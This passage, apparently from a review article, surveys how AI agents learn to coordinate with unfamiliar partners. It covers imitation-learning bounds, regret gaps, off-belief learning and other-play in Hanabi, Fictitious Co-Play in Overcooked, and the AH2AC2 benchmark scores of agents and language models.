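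Loftin and colleagues also conclude that a failed opening can make the partner lose everything it could have gained. But in their proof, they calculate this loss from the payoffs of the type the newcomer wrongly assumes, not those of the partner's real type, so the probability of failure is better supported than the size of the loss.

Copying a partner for the whole episode would take far more data. A player that learns may respond to everything that has happened so far, and each stage multiplies the number of possible histories by N². With two actions, there are about 1.1 trillion histories after 20 stages. Loftin and colleagues reduce this burden with a strategy they call imitate-then-commit:

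- The newcomer imitates the population for the first m stages.
- It records how often each pair of actions occurred. Let zᵢⱼ be the share of stages in which the newcomer played i and the partner played j, and zⱼ the share in which the partner played j.
- It picks one of the partner's actions j at random, with probability zⱼ.
- For the remaining stages, it plays each action i with probability zᵢⱼ/zⱼ, which is how often it played i when the partner played j.

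Suppose the newcomer and its partner take turns at the bridge during the imitation phase, so that each goes half the time while the other waits. The newcomer then commits, with equal probability, to always going or always waiting, and a consistent partner learns to do the opposite. Averaged over these two outcomes, the partner can still earn 0.75 per stage, as it did when they took turns, but within any one episode the same driver always goes first.

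A partner that best responds to the newcomer's commitment earns at least as much, on average over the random choice, as it did in the imitation phase. The newcomer can therefore stop imitating once play has approached a good equilibrium. Loftin and colleagues call the commitment coercive because a self-interested partner will either keep to the current pattern or move to one that is better for itself.

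They measure success by altruistic regret, the amount by which the partner's payoff falls short of what it would get in the Pareto-optimal equilibrium that is worst for it. If members are consistent over the whole episode and compatible within the first m stages, they show that the expected altruistic regret per stage is at most

2δ + d(K) + (2(T − m)/T + 1)ε.

The term d(K) accounts for imitation errors and equals N²⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾|Θ|m² log K / K, capped at m, where |Θ| is the number of types. It grows exponentially with m, the length of the imitation phase, but not with the length of the episode.

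With two actions, eight types and five stages of imitation, d(K) falls to 0.1 at about 155 million recorded episodes. By the same formula, imitating for all 20 stages would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ episodes. The strategy therefore greatly reduces the data required, but 155 million episodes is still impractical. The formula gives an amount of data that is sufficient in the worst case, so learning from a real population might take much less. Loftin and colleagues did not test the strategy experimentally. They also assume that the records include each player's type, but recordings of people rarely reveal their preferences so directly.

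*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) applies the same definitions and bound to AI assistants. In its example, a team leader named Alice teaches an assistant how to communicate with her colleagues. The assistant keeps giving blunt updates and ignores people's constraints when it assigns work, so the team stops mentioning those constraints. The assistant doesn't ask about them, and Alice eventually abandons it.

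Colleagues may never withhold information from each other in this way, so an assistant trained on their conversations might not learn to ask follow-up questions. Çelikok and colleagues argue that imitating human conversations may therefore be the wrong training objective. Their article is purely theoretical, and its bound would be hard to apply to conversation. If each side had only 1,000 possible messages, the factor N²⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ would already be 10¹² for a single exchange.

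### Players with different interests

At the bridge, both drivers want to avoid a standoff, but each would rather go first. The one-stage game has two Pareto-optimal equilibria, one for each order. A newcomer that always goes first leaves its partner with 0.5 per stage. The newcomer's altruistic regret is zero, because 0.5 is also what the partner gets in the partner's worse equilibrium. But if the population normally takes turns, the partner gets a third less than usual.

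The formal definition of compatibility doesn't handle turn-taking well either. Drivers who take turns average 0.75 each, but in each of the two equilibria one of them would get 1. They therefore fail the test unless ε is at least 0.25, even though many people would consider taking turns the fairest convention.

Equilibrium is an even weaker standard in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 2 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so a newcomer that defects along with its partner counts as successful by this standard.

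When interests conflict, records can show how a group divides the benefits of cooperation, but not whether a newcomer should accept that division. They may also lack examples of how members respond to someone who tries to change it.

### What a group would do in situations it avoids

Suppose drivers queue at the bridge because anyone who pushes in gets blocked. Nobody pushes in, so the records contain no blocking. A newcomer can copy everything in the records and still not know that it should block a queue-jumper. This does no harm while the others keep queuing, but a driver who discovers it can push in ahead of the newcomer.

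Research on multi-agent imitation deals with this problem. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, study a mediator that recommends an action to every member of a group, much as a navigation app suggests routes to drivers. The mediator learns its policy σ from records of an expert policy σ_E. Jᵢ(σ) is what member i earns if everyone follows the recommendations, and Jᵢ(σ, φ) is what it earns if it alone departs from them by following some rule φ. There are two ways to compare the policies:

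- The value gap is the largest value of Jᵢ(σ_E) − Jᵢ(σ) for any member, or the most that anyone loses under the learned policy if everyone obeys.
- The regret of a policy is the largest value of Jᵢ(σ, φ) − Jᵢ(σ) for any member and rule, or the most that anyone can gain by disobeying. The regret gap is the regret of the learned policy minus that of the expert.

Tang and colleagues prove that a learned policy can match the expert's behaviour exactly, and so have no value gap, but still have a regret gap that grows in proportion to the length of the task. In their example, one member can disobey and take the group to a state that the expert's group never visits, so the records do not show what the expert would recommend there.

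A small value gap is enough for a newcomer whose partners have fixed policies, but the regret gap matters when partners can change their policies to benefit from the newcomer's mistakes.

Better coverage of the possible states narrows the regret gap. If every state makes up at least a share β of the expert's play, the bound on this gap for ordinary imitation is proportional to 1/β. Tang and colleagues' MALICE algorithm removes this factor by reweighting the recorded states, which makes the bound 100 times smaller when β is 1%. Their other algorithm, BLADES, works without this coverage, but it needs the expert to say what to do in states that a disobedient member might reach.

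In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) calculated how many recorded episodes behavioural cloning needs to leave players little to gain by deviating. In the two-player zero-sum games they focus on, the bound on this gain is proportional to C/√N, where N is the number of episodes, so halving the bound takes four times as many. C measures how much more often the players would visit a state after their best deviations than they do in the records. If a deviation leads to a state that never appears in the records, C is infinite. Freihaut and colleagues also prove that in some games, no method that relies only on a fixed set of records can succeed, even with unlimited data and full knowledge of how actions change the state.

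This failure can occur in a game with just three states, as Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025) show in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*. The second player can either move to a state where nobody gains anything or start a guessing game that favours the first player. Against a skilled first player, the second player avoids the guessing game, so it never appears in the records. A first player trained on these records has not learned how to play the guessing game, and the second player can exploit this by starting it.

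The paper also shows that an algorithm that can question the expert during training needs a number of answers proportional to 1/ε² to reduce the possible gain from deviating to ε. The best earlier guarantee required a number proportional to 1/ε⁸. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many answers with the new algorithm, compared with 256 times as many under the earlier guarantee.

These learners do not know the game's rewards. A designer with a full simulator could learn to play the guessing game safely through practice, without any records, because equilibria in two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable. In a coordination game, practice could lead to any of several conventions for the missing state. The designer therefore most needs records of states where several equilibria remain possible after practice.

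Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, confirm that exact imitation of an equilibrium guarantees an equilibrium if the records cover every state. Visiting the same states as the recorded players does not guarantee one. In one of the paper's cooperative games, the recorded players gain an average of 2/3 per step, while a learned pair visits each state just as often but loses 1 per step. Methods that use records of states without actions could fail in the same way.

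The same paper gives a more encouraging result for experts with dominant strategies, which are best whatever the other players do. If the cloning error is ε, a player can gain at most 2nε/(1 − γ)² by deviating, where n is the number of players and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. For two players with an error of 0.01, this limit is 4 when γ = 0.9, compared with a largest possible gain of 20. When γ = 0.99, the limit is 400, which is uninformative because the largest possible gain is 200. The result also does not cover conventions that a newcomer has to learn, such as driving on the left, because following them is best only if the others do the same.

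*Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) extends the distinction to models of very large populations, where an agent can also earn a high reward while far from equilibrium. There is less practical evidence on these problems. According to *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026), most multi-agent imitation experiments rely on strong assumptions or cover only cooperative tasks.

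### Learning without a simulator

Without a simulator, a newcomer must learn both the rules of the task and the group's convention from the same records. Coordination is even harder if the whole team is learning this way. Suppose two agents have records of pairs who always matched, half the time on left and half on right. Both actions look equally good because the records contain no mismatches. If each agent picks a side independently at random, they will fail to match half the time.

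Agents that learn together from recorded data must agree on a strategy and then adjust to each other's exact behaviour. Barde, Foerster and colleagues (2023), in *A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem*, call these two problems strategy agreement and strategy fine-tuning. A newcomer with fixed teammates has an easier task than agents that are all still learning, because it only has to identify and adopt its teammates' strategy. Barde and colleagues found that agents trained with existing offline methods failed to coordinate even in a simple repeated game.

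MOMA-PPO uses the records to build a substitute simulator. It trains seven neural networks to predict the next state and reward, and keeps the best five. The agents then practise together in the simulator for a few steps at a time, starting from recorded situations, so they can find out that their strategies clash. To keep them from relying too heavily on poor predictions, the program lowers their reward where the five networks disagree and stops the practice if the disagreement becomes too large. MOMA-PPO significantly outperformed existing methods, including in simulated robot tasks where each agent saw only part of the situation. But agents that must stay close to the records may never discover goals far from them.

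In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents without a simulator and tested them with human partners. They wanted an agent to improve its partner's habits rather than just follow them. In their version of Overcooked, they collected 20 games between people playing under the ordinary rules, and five in which one player also had a small reward for moving ingredients to counters. Each game lasted 1,200 steps. The algorithm learned from these games but lowered its value estimates for actions that the players had not taken.

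Hong and colleagues then changed the rewards. In one kitchen, a soup was worth twice as much if the human partner delivered it. The agent learned to leave a plate near its partner, who picked it up and served the soup. No recorded player had used this strategy, but some had put plates down on counters and others had picked up plates nearby, and the algorithm combined the two behaviours.

In tests with ten people, the agent scored higher on average than both clones of the recorded players and an agent trained in a simulator with a population of self-play partners. Hong and colleagues note that the team earned much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. This is weak evidence that the partner had changed, because the first 100 steps include the time it takes to make the first soup.

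A second experiment gives better evidence. Soups made only with tomatoes were worth double, and the agent estimated its partner's current strategy from recent play. It learned to block the way to the onions until the partner went for tomatoes. With people, it scored higher than agents that ignored the partner's strategy did. With a scripted partner that always fetched onions, all the agents scored about the same, so the advantage probably came from changing what people did.

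The same ten people took part in both experiments. Hong and colleagues note that Overcooked is much simpler than most real collaboration, and they warn that an agent with the wrong objective could use its influence to make people's decisions worse.

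## Learning from data compared with zero-shot coordination on the same tests

Researchers have compared agents trained on human records with agents trained without them mainly in two games, Overcooked and Hanabi. In Overcooked, each kind of agent has done better in some comparisons. In Hanabi, which kind does better depends on how many recorded games the designer has.

### Hanabi and the first tests of other-play

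In Hanabi, two to five players can see each other's cards but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build a stack of each colour in ascending order. Every card on a stack is worth one point, so a perfect score is 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of the team's eight hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when it has lost all three.

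Hints are scarce, so good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. For example, two players could agree that a hint about red cards also means "play your newest card". A partner who doesn't know the rule will misread the hint.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods and paired each agent with the others trained by the same method. Other-play, which trains an agent with randomly relabelled copies of its own policy, treated the five colours as interchangeable. Two of the methods included an auxiliary task of predicting whether each of the agent's own cards was playable, safe to discard or still unknown.

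| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with auxiliary task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play greatly improved cross-play while barely lowering the score with training partners. The auxiliary task alone helped slightly more, although it doesn't directly address symmetries. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards.

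One self-play agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while another used it to mean "play your second card". Other-play rules out conventions that depend on a particular colour, but it still allows a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and one of the other-play agents learned this convention.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play agent that had trained with the auxiliary task and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 shuffled decks and tied on two (p = 0.004).

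The teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent, but kept the points they had scored. Many later tests give a lost game 0 points. Under that rule, the average scores could not have exceeded 13.75 and 3.75, even if every other game had been perfect.

### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) introduced a method that prevents secret conventions by controlling what agents infer from each other's actions. In ordinary self-play, one agent starts to give a hint in certain situations, and its partner learns to infer those situations from the hint. This gives the first agent a reason to keep using the hint that way, so a hint can come to have any meaning.

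To break this loop, the designer fixes the policy that agents use to interpret past actions. Let τᵢ be everything player i has seen and done so far, and let τ be a full history of the game, including the cards that player i can't see. If all the players had followed some policy π₀, Bayes' rule would give each possible history the probability

B(τ | τᵢ) = P₀(τ) / Σ P₀(τ′).

Here P₀(τ) is the probability of that history under π₀, and the sum runs over all the histories that would look the same to player i. Training then has four steps:

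- The designer chooses π₀. For the first level, this policy picks legal moves at random.
- The program plays many games with π₀ and trains a neural network, the belief model, to estimate the hidden cards from what a player has seen.
- The program trains a new policy π₁. To value an action, it draws possible histories from the belief model and estimates the return if the player takes that action and everyone follows π₁ afterwards.
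- For the next level, π₁ takes the place of π₀, and the program repeats the process.

The agent therefore interprets the past as if π₀ had produced it, but plans for a future in which everyone follows π₁.

The cat-and-dog game of Hayler and colleagues illustrates the first level. Alice can signal to Bob with a free light or give up some reward to show him the animal. If Bob assumes that Alice uses the light at random, he learns nothing from seeing it on, so Alice does better by showing him the animal. Separately trained agents should all reach this solution because they start from the same assumption about the light.

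A first-level Hanabi agent similarly takes hints almost literally. *Off-Belief Learning* calls such a policy grounded and shows that, in theory, any π₀ that ignores its observations leads to the best grounded policy. A π₀ that moves at random is a practical choice because it exposes the belief model to many different situations.

A second-level agent assumes that past hints came from a first-level player, who gives hints for a reason. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, describe a hand in which the hints and visible cards leave a card with a 3/8 chance of being playable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a first-level partner would have given the latest hint 60% of the time if the card was playable and 10% of the time if it was not. The chance that the card is playable is then

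(3/8 × 0.6) / (3/8 × 0.6 + 5/8 × 0.1) ≈ 78%.

The second-level agent can therefore play a card that would be too risky if the hint were taken literally, without having agreed beforehand on what the hint means.

Fukushima and colleagues measured this effect in five levels of trained agents. For each card played, they calculated the risk of failure from literal information alone. The average risk was 7.8% at the first level, where about 6% of the cards failed, and 24.1% at the highest, where about 2% failed. The gap between predicted and actual failure rates grew from 1.6 to 21.7 percentage points, compared with 26.2 points in games between people. Both agents and people succeed with cards that look risky if hints are taken literally, though the similar gap doesn't prove that they use the same conventions.

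In *Off-Belief Learning*, the agents did about as well as other-play agents with their training partners and significantly better in cross-play. Even the first-level agents worked better with a clone of human players than agents from any earlier method. The designers still have to agree on a starting policy and a number of levels, but Treutlein and colleagues would let them share high-level choices of this kind.

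### Fictitious Co-Play in Overcooked

Designers can also prepare an agent for strangers by training it with a wide range of simulated partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call their version of this approach Fictitious Co-Play:

- Train several agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point.
- Save copies of each agent at several stages of its training.
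- Freeze all the copies and train a newcomer to play well with the whole collection.

Partners from separate training runs have different conventions, and copies from earlier in training are less skilled. The newcomer learns a best response to this population, which may not resemble any real group.

Strouse and colleagues tested Fictitious Co-Play, which uses no human data, in Overcooked. They compared it with self-play, training in a population, and Carroll and colleagues' best response to a player cloned from recorded human games. Fictitious Co-Play scored significantly higher than all three with unfamiliar simulated agents and with people. People also strongly preferred it as a partner.

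This result is weaker evidence about conventions than it appears, because Gessler and colleagues found that coordination failures in the original Overcooked come largely from unfamiliar states. Fictitious Co-Play exposes the newcomer to many such states, since unskilled partners leave dishes in odd places and stand in the way. A newcomer trained with a clone may see less variety, so it could do worse even if the clone followed people's conventions more closely.

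*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found evidence for both explanations. Its method, CoMeDi, trains a set of policies to do well with copies of themselves but badly with each other, while discouraging them from deliberately playing badly to lower their scores with unfamiliar partners. People then played with an agent trained on these policies. The convention learned by ordinary self-play suited only half of the situations in which the conventions differed, so the agent needed to have learned the others too. It also coped better when people departed from all the conventions it had learned, and it was the only agent tested that scored above the average for games with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

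A simulated population can still leave out things that people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where the tomatoes are far away, so self-play agents learn to cook only onion soup, which takes fewer moves. When a person who dislikes onions tries to make tomato soup, an agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play ruins the plan. Even a few recorded games with this person would have shown the preference.

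Which approach does better can vary within a single study. Liang and colleagues found that in Counter Circuit, people scored more with the agent trained on a simulated population, while in the kitchen with two soups, they scored more with the best response to a clone.

### Human-like partners for a shared test

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (AH2AC2) compares both kinds of method in Hanabi, where a newcomer has to understand its partner's hints and cope with unfamiliar situations. The organisers collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. The players follow the H-group conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) describes these as a system that an online community publishes and teaches.

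One H-group rule concerns the "chop", the oldest card in a player's hand that no hint has pointed out, which the player will normally discard next. A hint that includes the chop means the partner should save or play that card. A hint that points out several new cards but not the chop means the partner should play the newest of them, either immediately or once an earlier card is in place. A partner who took the hint literally would learn the colour or number of the cards, but not which one to play.

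The organisers first trained clones that predict a player's next move from the game so far. The clones were fragile. The two used for two-player games lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of games with copies of themselves, and the two for three-player games did so in 76% and 66%. The organisers therefore continued training each clone by self-play, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. With π for the policy in training and τ for the frozen clone, the program had to

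minimise (1 − λ) L_self-play(π) + λ D(τ ‖ π).

The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.3. The penalty is the form of KL divergence closest to the supervised term in observationally augmented self-play (OSP). The resulting human proxies lost fewer than 0.4% of games. When playing with copies of themselves, they averaged about 22.8 points in two-player games and 21.0 in three-player games.

The organisers checked in several ways that the proxies still played like people:

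- The proxies coordinated well with the original clones. One three-player clone averaged only 7.19 with copies of itself, but 18.92 when it joined two proxies.
- In two-player games that the clones had not seen in training, a proxy's most likely move matched the person's 63% of the time. This was 3 and 8 percentage points lower than for the original clones. The person's move was among the proxy's four most likely moves 95% of the time.
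- When a hint token was available, the two-player proxies gave a hint on 45% and 48% of turns, compared with 47% for people.
- In one game that the organisers analysed move by move, the proxies followed the H-group conventions on 88% of turns.

A further experiment shows that the penalty is essential. The organisers started several agents from the same two-player clone and varied only λ. With no penalty, the agent learned to play well with itself but played badly with the clone. It predicted 33% of people's moves, compared with 57% when λ was 0.08 and 67% for the clone. Bakhtin and colleagues had seen the same drift away from human play in Diplomacy.

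Entrants receive 1,858 two-player games and 1,221 three-player games. In each set, 1,000 games are for training and the rest are for checking progress. The organisers keep all other games and the proxies private. According to AH2AC2's *Evaluation*, a guide for entrants, teams must register their experiment in advance. They can test their connection as often as they like, but only with partners that move at random. Official runs are limited, which makes it hard to tune an agent to the proxies.

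The official test consists of 1,000 two-player games and 1,000 three-player games. In the three-player games, the entrant's agent can fill one or two seats, much like the mixed teams that Tucker and colleagues use.

### Two-player results

The challenge opened with the scores below, which the organisers obtained by running existing methods themselves. Each cell gives the mean, with the median in brackets. A lost game scores 0.

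| Agent | Human games for training | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 (22) | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 1,000 | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| Self-play anchored to a clone | 1,000 | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
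| DeepSeek-R1 with written conventions | None | 9.91 (0) | 14.62 (18) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 (0) | 14.38 (18) |
| Clone alone | 1,000 | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |
| Best response to a clone, all data | About 100,000 or 46,000 | 22.59 (23) | 18.80 (19) |

Which approach scores higher can depend on the amount of data. With 1,000 human games, the best response to a clone scored 1.6 points less than off-belief learning, which used no human games. With about 100 times as many games, the best response scored 1.6 points more than off-belief learning and almost matched the proxies' own average of 22.76.

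The organisers did not test any amounts in between. If each tenfold increase in data raised the score by the same amount, the best response would overtake off-belief learning at around 10,000 games. This is a rough estimate from two points, and the real curve could be quite different.

The result with all the data may also exaggerate how well the agent would do with people. The agent practised with a clone trained on the same records as the clones used to make the proxies, so its training partner closely resembled its test partners. In Overcooked, Liang and colleagues found that an agent trained against a clone did as well as a rival agent when each was paired with a human proxy, but much worse than the rival when each was paired with people.

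The challenge also measures how well agents predict people's moves, and the order is very different from the order by score. The clone alone predicted moves better than any of the other agents trained on 1,000 games or fewer. Its cross-entropy loss of 0.86 means it typically gave the person's actual move a probability of about 42%. The best response had a loss of 10.82, equivalent to a probability of about 0.002%, yet it scored 17 points more than the clone when playing with the proxies. A good partner has to understand people's hints and give hints they can understand, but when several moves would work, it doesn't have to choose the same one a person would.

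The clone played so badly partly because of the records it learned from. None of the released two-player games scored below 13, so they include no lost games and probably few recoveries from serious trouble. The clone therefore had little to imitate once its mistakes led to a bad position.

Anchored self-play scored only 12.76 with 1,000 games, although the organisers made the proxies using the same method with far more data. The clone trained on those games may have been too inaccurate to guide self-play towards the H-group conventions. Half an hour of recordings was enough for Cornelisse and colleagues' driving agents, but a Hanabi agent has to learn many separate rules about what hints mean.

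Other-play's median of 19 is far above its mean of 13.91, so it often played well but also lost many games. If it averaged 20 points in the games it finished, it lost about three in ten of all its games. Its low average is consistent with the theory, which guarantees good results only with partners that also use other-play. The organisers trained this agent themselves with a simpler network, so its score does not show how the agents from 2020 would have done.

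The Fictitious Co-Play agent trained with 144 partners, four copies of each of 36 self-play agents. This variety helped much less than it had in Overcooked, where an agent can see what its partner is doing. In Hanabi, an agent has to interpret its partner's hints, and the conventions of the 36 self-play agents may all be unlike the H-group's. The organisers trained only one Fictitious Co-Play agent because of the cost, so another run might have done better or worse.

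With 1,000 games per agent, the standard error of a mean score is at most 0.4 points, so off-belief learning's lead over the best response to a small clone is unlikely to be due to the particular decks. The difference of 0.1 between Fictitious Co-Play and other-play is too small to show which is better. The standard error does not account for variation between training runs or differences in the care that went into each agent. For example, the organisers took the off-belief agent from an earlier release, but trained the best response themselves using a simple network with no memory of previous turns.

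The tests did not include OSP or adversarial self-play. Anchored self-play is the method in the table most similar to OSP, but the two differ, so its score does not establish how well OSP would do with the same 1,000 games.

### Three-player results

This comparison omits off-belief learning, the strongest two-player method that used no human data, because no trained three-player version was available. Among the agents trained specifically for Hanabi with either the released data or no human data, anchored self-play scored highest at 14.03, followed by other-play at 12.87. The score for the best response to a clone fell to 11.89.

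The quality of the clone probably explains much of this reversal. Three-player clones lost most of their games even when trained on the full dataset. When a newcomer practises with such a partner, the game will often end early, whatever the newcomer does. In anchored self-play, the clone only influences the agents' choices, and they can learn to avoid its mistakes. With all the data, the best response's score rose to 18.80, about two points below the proxies' own average of 20.86.

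### Language models

The organisers also gave descriptions of the game to DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training for Hanabi. One version included the basic H-group conventions. A written rule book can replace recorded behaviour when a group has put its conventions into words. In two-player games, the conventions raised the model's average score from 5.43 to 9.91, but it still scored 0 in at least half the games. In three-player games, they made almost no difference.

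DeepSeek-R1 had the highest three-player average of the agents without access to all the data, but it led anchored self-play by only 0.6 points. It played just 100 games, so the standard error of its average was probably close to 1 point. The published three-player instructions also contain a mistake. They list three hint tokens and eight lives instead of eight hint tokens and three lives, although another line correctly mentions three lives. The model has since been superseded, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

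In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, below the level of experienced players. Most teams consisted of copies of one model, and teams kept their points when they lost all their lives. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points in two-player games under these conditions. Its much lower score in the challenge could come from unfamiliar partners, stricter scoring or both.

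In one test, Ramesh and colleagues combined two models. Teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, while teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9. Replacing one o4-mini player with Grok 3 Mini raised the score by about 1.7 points. The mixed teams' scores did not collapse, as those of separately trained self-play agents often do when paired, perhaps because both models have general knowledge of how people communicate. But the experiment covered only one pair of models, and the study did not pair any models with people or human proxies. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may play better, although Hayler and colleagues found that newer models were not reliably better at avoiding arbitrary signals.

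### From proxies to people

The challenge's organisers say that their proxies still need testing in games with people. The proxies reproduce many features of recorded play, but they don't learn new conventions during a series of games, as a person might. They also represent only one community, which uses the H-group system. Its players combine the system's many techniques in different ways, but someone who learned Hanabi at home may know none of them.

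Fukushima and colleagues expect players on hanab.live to rely on conventions more than casual players do, which could favour agents trained on the site's records. A method that scores well with the proxies may do less well with people such as the board game club members who tested other-play in 2020. That test also counted points from lost games, so its average of 15.75 cannot be compared directly with other-play's 13.91 in the challenge.

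People look for meaning in the hints of an unfamiliar agent. Fukushima and colleagues analysed about 2,000 games in which 228 people played with one of three rule-based agents. Two of the agents chose hints to get the person to take a particular action, while the third just gave informative hints. Judged on literal information alone, the cards people played had a 38% to 41% chance of failing with all three agents. But the share that actually failed ranged from 14.4% to 34.4%, and was highest with the agent whose hints did not express an intention. The difference also appeared when the same person played with more than one type of agent. An agent that gives hints only for their literal content can therefore mislead a human partner, even if it has no secret convention.
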